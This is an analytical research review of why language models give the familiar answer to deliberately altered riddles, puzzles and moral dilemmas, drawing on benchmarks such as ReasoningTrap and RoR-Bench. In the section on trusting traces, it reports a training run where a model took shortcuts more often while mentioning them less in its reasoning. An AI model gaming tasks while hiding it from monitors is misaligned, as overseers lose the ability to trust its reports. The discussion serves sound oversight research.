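The comparison with people is also limited, because the researchers excluded trials in which the participant already knew the riddle (only eight of 600). Someone who has never heard a riddle can't recall its answer or suspect that the writer meant the familiar version. The participants' success shows that the altered questions are easy to answer as written, but it is little evidence of how people who know the originals would do. The Moses illusion suggests that they might do worse.

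### What the models had memorized

To find out which riddles the models had memorized, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. A shorter opening often didn't identify the riddle, and a longer one left little to complete except a stock question such as "How is that possible?" All nine models could finish the riddle about an echo almost perfectly, but there were other riddles that none of them could finish.

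| Model | Riddles completed nearly word for word | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
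| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models that had memorized the most riddles tended to do worst on the altered ones. The researchers also compared recall and accuracy on each riddle, adjusting for differences in overall model ability and riddle difficulty. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

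The odds ratio for each standard deviation of closer recall was 1.43 on the genuine riddle and 0.76 on its altered twin. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If a model started with a 50% chance of solving each riddle, its chance would rise to about 59% on the genuine one and fall to about 43% on the altered one.

This result favors recall only slightly, because it is still a fame effect and a difference in priors could also explain it. The evidence for recall is that some of the effect seems to come from differences in how well the models knew the same riddle, while the share of users who want the original is the same whichever model they ask. A defender of the charitable reading can answer that each model has to estimate that share from its own training text, so the estimates may differ.

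Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it used a trick on only about 3% of the altered ones. A strong memory of the original therefore doesn't force a model to substitute the familiar version, and it can't fully explain why the other models failed.

### Whether the errors were a rational bet

*The Riddle Riddle* considers the argument that these errors are rational, since nearly everything on the internet that looks like a riddle has a trick and a model that expects one will usually be right. The paper responds that whether we call this pattern matching or rational inference from surface features, the models "do not evaluate problem content" to see if a trick is called for.

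This is a good answer to the argument they consider, because such a bet uses only the prior. But the claim about content is too strong. The models used tricks on 83% of the genuine riddles and 50% of the altered ones, so the changed words had a considerable but insufficient effect.

The answer also leaves out the possibility that the models may have treated the changes as mistakes. A reader could study the content closely, decide that the writer had misquoted the riddle, and answer the original. The instructions didn't specify that the wording was deliberate. But the altered echo riddle differs too much from the original to be a slip. The original begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", and the altered version describes something with a mouth, ears and a body that feels the wind. "What do you call a fly with wings?" could be a slip, because a writer who meant "without" could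 easily have typed "with".

The researchers have released their data, so someone could check whether models fell back on the original more often for changes like the one to the fly. A higher rate would support the charitable-reading defence, though with 30 riddles the comparison would be rough.

### Extended reasoning and newer models

The researchers tested all nine models without extended reasoning, which may make the failures look more persistent than they are. On the altered puzzles that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 89 of 149, compared with 44 for GPT-4o. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. But extended reasoning didn't help Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the altered problems from Yan and colleagues, where it scored 27 without extended reasoning and 25 with it. That may be because a fifth of those problems have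 no solution, and models are poor at concluding that a question can't be answered.

Newer models are very good at ordinary riddles. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), which tested models including GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, calls plain riddles "the solved genre". Of 193 puzzles that all nine models attempted, 75 were riddles, and all but three of those were solved by at least one model. These results don't show how the same models would handle altered riddles, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the genuine ones but only about a third of the altered ones. Nobody appears to have published results for the latest models on the altered riddles.

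### Hiding the original

Another way to study the effect of fame is to disguise a problem's source while keeping its logic. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* does this with 64 of its altered puzzles. For example, chameleons that change color become football fans who switch teams. All nine models did better on the disguised versions, by about 11 points on average (from 52% to 62%). The familiar wording evidently did some harm. But the models still failed 38% of the disguised puzzles, which were very easy, so by this measure fame accounts for only about a fifth of the failures on altered puzzles. The true share could be higher if the models sometimes recognized the original puzzles despite the disguise.

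When the familiar answer is right, disguising the problem lowers accuracy instead. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave models famous probability paradoxes and disguised versions with the same structure. Accuracy was nearly perfect on most of the famous versions and fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised ones. Stronger models sometimes named the paradox behind the disguise, so the drop probably understates how much the familiar wording helped.

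One of their disguised problems also changes the right answer. In the familiar Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door. In the altered version, two doors hide sheep, and the contestant secretly wants one particular sheep because its billionaire owner would pay a great deal to get it back. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, chooses at random among the other doors hiding sheep and reveals the ordinary one.

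This time the contestant should stay. If the first door hides the billionaire's sheep, the host must reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host can reveal either sheep and picks the ordinary one half the time. Staying therefore wins two times out of three. Several models still recommended switching. They can't have assumed that the user had mistyped the familiar puzzle, because no one would add a billionaire's lost sheep by accident when asking about a car. But this is only one problem, and a fairly hard one, so some models may have worked it out from scratch and made a mistake.

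### The trolley problem by name and by description

The evidence from moral dilemmas is thinner. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) compared prompts that only named the trolley problem with prompts that described it. The first kind began "You know the Trolley Problem" and included the question "Should I pull the lever?" The second described the tracks, the lever and the people before the same question. Himmelreich sent each prompt to four OpenAI models 100 times. The table shows how often they said yes, including in the footbridge version, with the large man.

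| Model | Lever, named | Lever, described | Footbridge, named | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever 14% of the time and no 17% of the time, and otherwise refused or gave no clear answer. Himmelreich attributes this to safety training that reacts to requests for advice, since GPT-4o said yes 99% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. But the version that described the dilemma also asked for advice, and GPT-4o never refused to answer it. The refusals seem to have required both a request for advice and a prompt that named the dilemma without describing it.

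In Himmelreich's earlier run of 1,000 requests, some of GPT-4o's unclear replies included a question about which version of the trolley problem the user meant. That is a sensible response to an ambiguous question, and a model could respond the same way to an altered dilemma if it treated the change as a possible mistake.

Both prompts concern the same famous dilemma, and neither changes the facts, so the comparison doesn't measure substitution. But it shows how other behaviors could be mistaken for a fame effect. If a model refuses to discuss the trolley problem but readily answers an obscure dilemma, its scores on the two will differ for reasons unrelated to recall or charity. When Himmelreich reworded the question so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, GPT-4o-mini still said yes 91% of the time. A model like that would appear to answer the familiar version of the dead-people trolley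 problem even if its answer reflected no judgment about either version.

GPT-4o also answered yes to the named version 30% of the time on March 5 but 14% nine days later, with the same prompt and model version. Anyone comparing famous and obscure dilemmas would therefore need to test both on the same day.

### Small edits to obscure dilemmas

Everyday dilemmas are much less famous. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts date from early 2025, which made it less likely that the four models had seen them. They removed a sentence from each post, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant remark. These edits changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts, about the same share as changed when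 a model judged the same post twice.

This is reassuring about obscure cases in only one respect. The edits were meant to leave the right verdict unchanged, so a model that ignored every small change would have done just as well.

One example suggests that models can respond to a small change when the story is unfamiliar. In a long post, a man asked if he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, given that caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him, so they had registered the change. Whether it should have altered the verdict is debatable, and the researchers chose the case because it was finely balanced. Similar additions across the whole collection changed about 11% of verdicts.

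Retelling a post from another point of view, without the forum's usual phrases, changed 24.3% of verdicts even though the conflict stayed the same. Turning a famous dilemma into an obscure one usually means retelling it, so when comparing answers to the two, some of the difference could come from the style of the new version.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have made the same alteration to a famous moral dilemma and an obscure one with the same structure. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a framework for giving psychological tests to models, is a useful starting point because it pairs the trolley problem with an equivalent decision about an airplane crash, but it alters neither.

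A researcher could pair the trolley problem with a new story in which flood water is heading for a cellar with five people inside, and opening a gate would divert it into a cellar with one person. Each story would have an ordinary version and an altered version in which the five are already dead. If the stories are well matched, a model should answer the ordinary versions in the same way. The researcher would count how often the model sacrifices the living person in each altered version. If it does so equally often in both, it has a problem that fame doesn't explain, such as comparing five with one and ignoring everything else.

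If the model fails more often on the trolley, the researcher could repeat the test with a note saying the wording is correct, and with a change that looks like a typo, to find out why. Each story should also have a version with an equally small but irrelevant change, such as describing the five people as tall, as Haas and colleagues recommend for moral tests in general.

The main difficulty is making the second story obscure enough. A choice between five lives and one is already famous, and a strong model might recognize the trolley problem even in a story about a flood. Reddit posts avoid this problem because each has a real original that few people know. The researcher would have to pick posts with a clear verdict and find a small change to each that reverses it.

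It might be cleaner to make dilemmas famous on purpose. A researcher could write 40 new ones, then train one copy of an open model on hundreds of retellings of the first 20 and another copy on hundreds of retellings of the rest. Every dilemma would then be familiar to one copy and new to the other, so differences between the stories couldn't explain the result. The note about the wording would still be necessary, because the training would also teach each copy that people often tell its 20 stories.

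## Whether models notice the change and take it for a mistake

Models that reason before they answer leave a written trace, which researchers can search for the changed detail. If a model took the detail for a slip, its trace may include that judgment. Suppose a model recommends pulling the lever in the dead-people trolley problem. In its trace, it might have handled the word "dead" in any of four ways.

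| What the model does with the change | What the trace might contain | Bearing on the charitable-reading defence |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentions it | A comparison of five lives with one | Fits the defence, but fits overlooking the word just as well |
| Restates it, then drops it | "Five dead people" in the opening summary and "five lives" later | Little support, unless the model gives a reason for dropping it |
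| Calls it a typo | A remark that the user probably didn't mean "dead" | Supports it |
| Accepts it | A statement that nobody on the main track can be saved, then advice to pull the lever | Counts against it |

A trace that calls "dead" a typo supports the defence's claim that charity explains the model's answer. It doesn't show whether correcting the supposed typo without telling the user is acceptable. Many users never see the trace, so they learn of the correction only if the model repeats its guess in the reply.

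A model that accepts the change is the hardest to defend as reading the dilemma charitably. It treats "dead" as what the user meant, so its advice can't be based on a guess that the user meant something else.

A model's silence about the change is harder to interpret, because people often correct slips without noticing. In one of the classic puzzles that Yan and colleagues altered for *Recitation over Reasoning*, a boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water drifts downstream for eight hours on a 3 km/h current, and the solver has to work out how long the return trip will take. The drifting boat covers only 24 km, so sailing back at 12 km/h against the current takes two hours. OpenAI's o1 answered 12 hours, because it calculated as if the boat had sailed downstream at 18 km/h. The reasoning that ChatGPT displayed didn't mention drifting.

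Yan and colleagues found that o1 also failed when they wrote "floating", but recognized the issue when they used both words together. A charitable reader would do the same, because a writer is unlikely to type two words for drifting by accident. But o1 may also have done better because two words are harder to overlook than one.

Some final answers also don't mention the change. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, four annotators read models' solutions to 97 altered puzzles and looked for material that belonged only to the original. They found such material in 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's solutions and 38 of o1's. In the most extreme cases, the model gave nearly the whole original solution, sometimes without acknowledging that the puzzle was different.

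### What ReasoningTrap measures

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate models that miss a changed condition from models that take it in but still answer wrongly. Their test, ReasoningTrap, has 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. The mathematics problems come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and MATH500, a standard test set. A language model proposed five changes to each original problem. A second model and then a human annotator removed versions that were contradictory, unsolvable or too close to the original, leaving 34 of 450 altered AIME problems and 50 of 650 from MATH500.

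The puzzles are much easier. In one, a car arrives at a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces, so the attendant can send it to an empty space. In the familiar version, a hotel with infinitely many rooms is full, and every guest has to move. Another puzzle states that 12 coins are identical and then asks which one is heavier. The 80 puzzles use only ten basic ideas, so they provide less independent evidence than 80 unrelated puzzles would.

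To measure whether a model had registered the stated conditions, Jang and colleagues gave the first 15 paragraphs of its reasoning to another model, GPT-4o mini. This judge decided whether any part resembled a step in the correct solution. The researchers then calculated accuracy among the attempts that passed:

accuracy given registration = attempts that registered the conditions and were correct ÷ attempts that registered the conditions

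Four of the models can answer with or without extended reasoning, which allows a direct comparison. These are their results on the puzzles:

| Model | Registered, reasoning off | Registered, reasoning on | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 96% | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 97% | 65% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 94% | 66% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 80% | 73% | 53% |

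With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B registered the conditions more often but solved far fewer puzzles. Its accuracy in attempts where it registered them fell from 74% to 38%. By these figures, it registered the conditions and still answered wrongly in about 59% of its attempts, compared with about 22% with reasoning off. Simple inattention can't explain most of those failures.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Reasoning made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet registered the conditions less often when it reasoned. On the altered AIME problems, Qwen3-32B's registration also fell from 91% to 77%, and its accuracy fell from 43% to 30%. Those results look more like models losing track of a condition during a long calculation. *When Thinking Fails* similarly reports that more than 20 models followed instructions less accurately when they reasoned in writing, partly because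 they neglected simple constraints.

The registration score is also imprecise. It works fairly well for the puzzles, because the first step of the correct solution often restates the changed condition, such as that all the coins are identical. But in a mathematics problem, a model might pass by giving a routine step that the original and altered solutions share. A model also passes whether it accepts the changed condition or mentions it only to reject it, so the score doesn't show how many of Qwen3-32B's failures involved a charitable reading.

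### When the familiar solution takes over

Jang and colleagues also tracked how the reasoning developed. They split each trace into paragraphs and used a program to score whether each paragraph was closer in meaning to the original problem's solution or the altered problem's. They call the share of paragraphs closer to the original's solution the contamination ratio. Accuracy hardly fell until this ratio reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, the ratio tended to grow as the trace went on.

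We would not expect a reader who spots a slip to drift gradually like this. Someone who decides early on that "van" should be "man" answers the question about the man from then on. A model that starts with the altered problem and ends with the original's solution seems to restate the changed condition and then drop it. It could still be reading charitably if it came to suspect a mistake halfway through, for example after finding the question strangely easy.

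### Input distrust

After reading the traces, Jang and colleagues described three ways in which models failed to follow the stated conditions. Models might keep reinterpreting the question instead of accepting its plain meaning, attend to only some of the instructions, or assume that the question contained a typo, a translation mistake or some other error. The researchers call the third "input distrust", and it is the behavior that the charitable-reading defence predicts.

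One model was given an altered version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The prompt included the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", but the model took this for a typo and went back to the usual Tower of Hanoi reasoning.

The defence is therefore right that models sometimes take a change for a mistake. If we trust the trace, that is why this model answered as it did. But taking the change for a mistake was a bad guess, so charity doesn't excuse the answer. Someone who wanted the ordinary puzzle would have had to write a sentence specifying which puzzle they meant and then add "not" by accident. Gibson's team found that readers are reluctant to assume even one accidental extra word, and here the extra word is in a sentence whose only purpose is to rule out the familiar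 version.

In another example, the model's reasoning is closer to the arguments for the defence. In the familiar version, a pair of rabbits breeds every month, and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model got this right with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it dismissed the literal meaning as "trivial", decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and produced the Fibonacci sequence.

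This model rejected the question as written because it was too easy. A charitable reader might doubt that anyone would ask about five corpses for the same reason. On the recall account, models don't interpret the question this way, so the example is evidence against the strict version of that account. The interpretation is still poor, because "permanently" can't mean "temporarily". Two striking examples also don't show how often models reason like this.

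Jang and colleagues concede that attributing an odd condition to user error "is not inherently incorrect", although it can undermine the solution they intended. They still count the resulting answers as failures, which is fair on a test where every change is deliberate. But some ordinary users do make mistakes, and the same suspicion might often help them.

### Telling the model that there are no errors

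A model that answers the familiar version because it treats the change as a possible typo should stop doing so when told that there is no typo. Jang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B without changing the question, as in the experiments that removed a misleading cue for human participants. They inserted into the model's response a statement that the problem contained no typographical errors and that the model had to follow the instructions as given. They tested three variants, based on the three patterns they had found in the traces.

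| Qwen3-32B | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added statement | 29.6% | 72.8% | 30.6% | 85.5% |
| Variant 1 | 42.7% | 75.7% | 40.5% | 85.5% |
| Variant 2 | 37.5% | 73.5% | 37.0% | 85.0% |
| Variant 3 | 36.0% | 69.9% | 32.0% | 87.0% |

Every variant helped with the altered problems, but none came close to closing the gap. On the AIME problems, the best one recovered 13 of the 43 percentage points between the altered and original versions, a gain of only four or five problems out of 34. If the whole gain came from models no longer taking the change for a mistake, charity would explain at most about a third of the gap. The true share is probably smaller, because the statement also tells the model to pay attention to the problem's conditions, which would help a model that had just forgotten them.

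The researchers got a larger gain by cutting the reasoning short. When they made Qwen3-32B answer after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose to 51%. Its accuracy on the originals, which need longer reasoning, fell sharply to 29%. The model may have had less time to reject the stated condition or less time to fall back on the familiar solution, and the gain on the altered problems fits either explanation.

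Comparing altered problems with originals is less reliable than it looks, because some of the altered problems have faulty answer keys. Jang and colleagues printed six of the mathematics problems in full, and three of them are wrong:

- One asks for every real number x that makes (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) equal 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but the fraction is undefined when x is −1.
- One asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), where the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and the first six are consecutive. The key gives 1/36, but (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4)/(7 × 8 × 9) is 1/84.
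- One asks for the least value of a + b when b can be any number above 1, so there is no least value.

A model that correctly solves a problem with a wrong answer key gets no credit, even if the prompt includes an assurance about typos. Part of the 43-point gap may therefore not come from substitution. The gains from the added statements are more trustworthy because the researchers used the same key with and without them, but wrong keys also limit how large those gains could be. The printed puzzles have no errors this serious.

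### Notices and examples in RoR-Bench

Yan and colleagues ran a similar test with more models and mostly simpler problems. On the 158 pairs in their RoR-Bench collection, the strongest models often scored more than 60 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1, for example, fell from 86% to 23%. Adding the notice described earlier, which guaranteed that the problems were correct, recovered only about five points on average. In another test, the researchers showed each model the original problem and its solution just before the altered one. In a third, they showed it five different altered problems with their solutions.

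| Model | Originals | Altered | Altered, with notice | Altered, with notice and the solved original | Altered, with five other altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 30% | 41% | 49% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81% | 27% | 37% | 41% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 27% | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 23% | 26% | 29% | 28% |

Showing a model the solved original tests the defence particularly well. If a colleague showed you a puzzle with its answer and then asked you a slightly different one, you wouldn't think she wanted the first answer again, since she had just given it to you. Even with the solved original and the notice, o1 failed about half the altered problems and DeepSeek-R1 failed 71%. Not every failure came from giving the familiar answer, but where these models did give it, it is hard to see what mistake a charitable reader would have been trying to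 correct.

In one of these problems, four people cross a river with a single swimming ring. In the original, they have to keep bringing the ring back, and the crossing takes 17 minutes. In the altered version, three of them can swim without it, so everyone can cross in 10 minutes. The researchers gave o1 the original, its solution and the notice, all translated into English, and o1 still had someone bring the ring back.

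Five altered examples should have a strong effect too. They show that the person asking likes to change famous problems, which makes it much more likely that another change is deliberate rather than a slip. The models' scores did rise, by about ten points on average among the nine the researchers highlighted, but mostly stayed below half of what they were on the originals.

At least one model took the notice into account and still got most of the altered problems wrong, so ignoring the notice can't fully explain the models' errors. When the notice was added, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%, in part because it became absurdly literal. Asked whether a coin game was fair, it replied that the problem hadn't defined fairness. Yet its score on the altered problems rose only from 21% to 32%.

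Some evidence also supports the defence. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the answers against an answer key. They had to tell it not to question the key, because otherwise it would find fault with the problem instead of the answer. So models do flag possible mistakes in altered problems, at least when they disagree with the official answer.

### Problems without a solution

The models did worst on the 32 altered problems that have no solution. In one, the task is to find a ball of a different weight using an inaccurate balance. No model identified more than 15% of these problems as unsolvable, and DeepSeek-R1 identified only 3%.

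A charitable reader has more reason to assume a mistake when a puzzle has no solution, because people who set puzzles nearly always believe they can be solved, and so the puzzle probably does contain a mistake. The notice that the problem is correct doesn't entirely remove this reason, since it could easily suggest that the problem has an answer. A worked example of another unsolvable problem is clearer, because it shows that the questioner will accept "there is no solution" as an answer.

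With both the notice and such an example, GPT-4.5's score rose from 13% to 58%. Many of its failures may well have come from an assumption about what questioners want or what kinds of answer they allow. DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11%. The charitable reading may therefore be a reasonable explanation for some models' errors but a poor one for others', even on the same problems.

A trolley problem with dead people on the track has an easy answer. But a model might assume that every trolley problem poses a real dilemma, much as these models assumed that every puzzle has a solution. A user could challenge that assumption by first showing the model a different altered dilemma with an easy answer.

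### How far to trust a trace

So far we have mostly taken the traces at face value, but a model may notice something without writing it down, and it may write down a reason that had little to do with its answer.

Google found an example of the first while training models to complete tasks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or earning a good score without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shortcut-related wording fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

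In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The experiment was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model, but it shows that a model can learn to leave something out of its trace while continuing to act on it. A trace that never mentions the word "dead" is therefore weak evidence that the model overlooked the word.

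A model's silence about typos is still some evidence that it doesn't suspect them. Even at the end of that run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, despite a penalty that discouraged mentioning them. There is no sign that anyone has penalized models for writing that a user may have made a typo, so a model that often suspected typos would probably mention some of them.

A trace can also be irrelevant to the answer. In one problem from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), each bass has 11 of a certain bone, each shark has the same number, and the question is how many a shark has. An experimental model labelled "swapped" correctly answered 11 after writing a trace about canned peas and canned broth. Every quantity in the trace was zero, so its argument did not produce the answer.

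Ordinary traces usually support their answers better. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that contained an error but ended in the right answer. In 22 of them, the error was in a side issue, in a line of reasoning that the model abandoned or repaired, or in a calculation that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. In one of these, the model had to predict whether a resonance frequency would go up or down in a question about a violin mute. It correctly answered "down", but only because it was reasoning about the amplitude instead of the frequency.

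This suggests the arguments are valid, but a valid argument may not have produced the answer. People, too, can give excellent reasons for things they had already decided to do. We need to know whether the model would have answered differently without the argument, and we can't learn that from reading the trace.

A model's claim that a changed condition is a typo is especially open to this doubt. The model may have begun the familiar solution, met a condition that doesn't fit, and called it a typo so that it could carry on. Similarly, someone who builds a bookcase from memory and has a screw left over might decide that the factory packed one too many, without having checked the instructions.

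The timing of a model's remark about a typo could help distinguish a charitable reading from a rationalization. If the model calls the changed word a typo before it starts on a solution, that judgment may have determined which question it answered. If it first works through the familiar solution and mentions a typo only when the changed condition conflicts with that solution, the remark looks more like a rationalization. Researchers could also delete the remark from the reasoning trace and have the model continue from there. If it still gives the familiar answer, the remark probably had little effect on the answer.

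Jang and colleagues came close to running this second test when they inserted statements into the model's own response saying that the problem had no typos. Qwen3-32B still got most of the altered problems wrong. This suggests that assuming a typo caused a minority of its failures in mathematics, though errors in the answer keys make the exact share hard to estimate.

Researchers often can't see the real trace. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, notes that companies with closed models tend to show generated summaries of the reasoning instead. A summary could easily leave out a passing remark about an odd word. This may also be why o4-mini registered the conditions in only 40% of its attempts at the ReasoningTrap puzzles, far less often than the open models. Some models may also have considerable control over what they write in their traces. As of October 2026, according to Cheng,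 Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher than all current models on a test of this ability. Such control is another reason to check traces against other evidence, such as the signals inside the model that researchers have examined for the car-wash question, though a model that has it doesn't necessarily use it to hide anything.

### From puzzles to moral dilemmas

All the evidence from ReasoningTrap and RoR-Bench comes from mathematics, puzzles and optical illusions, and from models released in 2025 or earlier. Jang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to subjects where correct reasoning looks different. Newer models may also behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever used a needless trick on the altered riddles discussed earlier, even without extended reasoning.

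Moral dilemmas may make it easier for a model to answer without mentioning the change. In a puzzle, the familiar method often conflicts with the new condition. For example, a model that tries to work out which of 12 identical coins is heavier will eventually find that its weighings balance. But when the five people in the trolley problem are already dead, a model can still compare one death with five, describe two ethical theories and recommend pulling the lever without reaching a step that fails.

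The ratings that Schröder and colleagues collected for reworded moral scenarios can't show whether models notice the change and take it for a mistake, because the models they tested didn't reason at length before answering. MOREBENCH does grade moral reasoning traces, on 1,000 scenarios such as deciding whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. Fifty-three people with a background in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about these scenarios should include or avoid, and gave each a weight from −3 to +3. The largest group of criteria is about whether the reasoning identifies the considerations that matter.

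The method would suit altered versions of famous dilemmas well, though none of the scenarios is one. For the dead-people trolley problem, the criteria could be whether the model states that the five are already dead, whether it later counts them as lives to be saved, whether it suggests that "dead" is a mistake, and whether it tells the user so. Together these criteria would separate the four kinds of trace, which a score for the final answer can't do.

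MOREBENCH requires each criterion to have a positive or negative weight, so a criterion for suspecting a mistake would have to add or subtract points. But a model that mentions a possible typo and then answers the question as written has done nothing wrong. It would be better to record the remark without scoring it, and to run each dilemma both with and without a note that the wording is deliberate. If models mention typos about as often with the note as without it, their remarks probably don't depend on evidence about the user.

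## Whether models have the conversational skill the defence needs

When asked about a trolley problem in which the five people are already dead, a model may discuss the ordinary version instead. According to the charitable-reading defence, the model has worked out what the user meant. Researchers can test for that skill without using altered dilemmas. The defence becomes less plausible if models often misunderstand speakers in simpler cases. Even if they usually understand them, a defender still has to show that a model used the skill when it answered the dilemma.

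### Tests of implicature

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 exchanges in which a reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther asks, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan says, "I have to work." The researchers ended one copy of each exchange with "which means no" and another with "which means yes". A model got an exchange right if it gave the sensible ending the higher probability. The researchers couldn't see the probabilities inside ChatGPT or GPT-4, so they had those two answer yes or no.

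People averaged 86%, and guessing would score 50%. Without worked examples, models trained only to predict text scored between 51% and 61%. GPT-4, which was also instruction-tuned, scored 82% and matched people when it reasoned step by step. The best models of 2023 could therefore resolve simple implicatures, but the defence needs models that can doubt a speaker's words, and these exchanges never required that.

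Later tests depended more on the situation. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) kept a question the same and changed who asked it and why. "Have you done your homework?" is an order when a stern father says it to a daughter who is playing a game. When a panicked student says it to her classmates, it is closer to a confession that she hasn't done hers. The model reads the question with one situation and picks the most likely meaning from five options. Each wrong option would be reasonable in some other situation, so the model can't identify the right one from the question alone.

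GPT-4o wrote most of the material, and 62 people checked it. On the 400 hardest items, OpenAI's o3 did best of the models with 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 65%, and people averaged 88%. (The paper's introduction gives GPT-4o's score as 76%, but its results table gives 62%.) Arai and Ren chose some of these items because models and people disagreed on them, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary conversation. On the full set of 819 items, GPT-4o got about 82%.

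The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. In one item, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with heavy groceries and confidently asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren found that models often attributed hostile motives where people didn't, which makes the models less charitable than people in the everyday sense. The defence uses the word in a different sense, though, since a reader can think badly of a speaker's motives and still be good at spotting slips.

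Models also made too much of small details. In another item, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request for less noise. The model chose an apology for not considering the child's love of music, apparently because of the word "sheepish". A model that gives one adjective that much weight should also notice "dead" in an altered trolley problem. It may miss the word there because the trolley problem, unlike the scene with the parent, has a famous original.

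### Telling models to reason by Grice's maxims

*Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) used 520 questions about irony, metaphor, indirect requests, polite lies and remarks that break one of Grice's maxims. The questions came from PragMega, a test that Jennifer Hu, Edward Gibson and others had used in 2023 to compare models with people.

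They compared two ordinary prompts, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning, with a prompt that summarized Grice's theory and told the model to use it in its reasoning. The Gricean prompt beat both on every model, by three to ten percentage points, and raised GPT-4o's score above the human average. The clearest improvement was on irony. Longer answers were only slightly more likely to be right, so the extra length doesn't seem to explain the gain.

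The summary might have taught the models something new or prompted them to use something they already knew. To separate these possibilities, Sato and colleagues also tried naming the theory without explaining it. Larger models still improved by about one to three points. A name contains almost no instruction, so this suggests the larger models had some relevant knowledge they weren't using, although the effect is small.

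This is awkward for the defence, which concerns what models do by default, without a summary of Grice in the prompt. If reminding a model to think about the speaker improves its interpretations, the model wasn't fully using that skill before. It could still have been using some of it, and most of its answers were already right. Nobody appears to have tried the Gricean prompt on altered dilemmas. Its effect there would be hard to predict, because the cooperative principle can support either reading of "dead".

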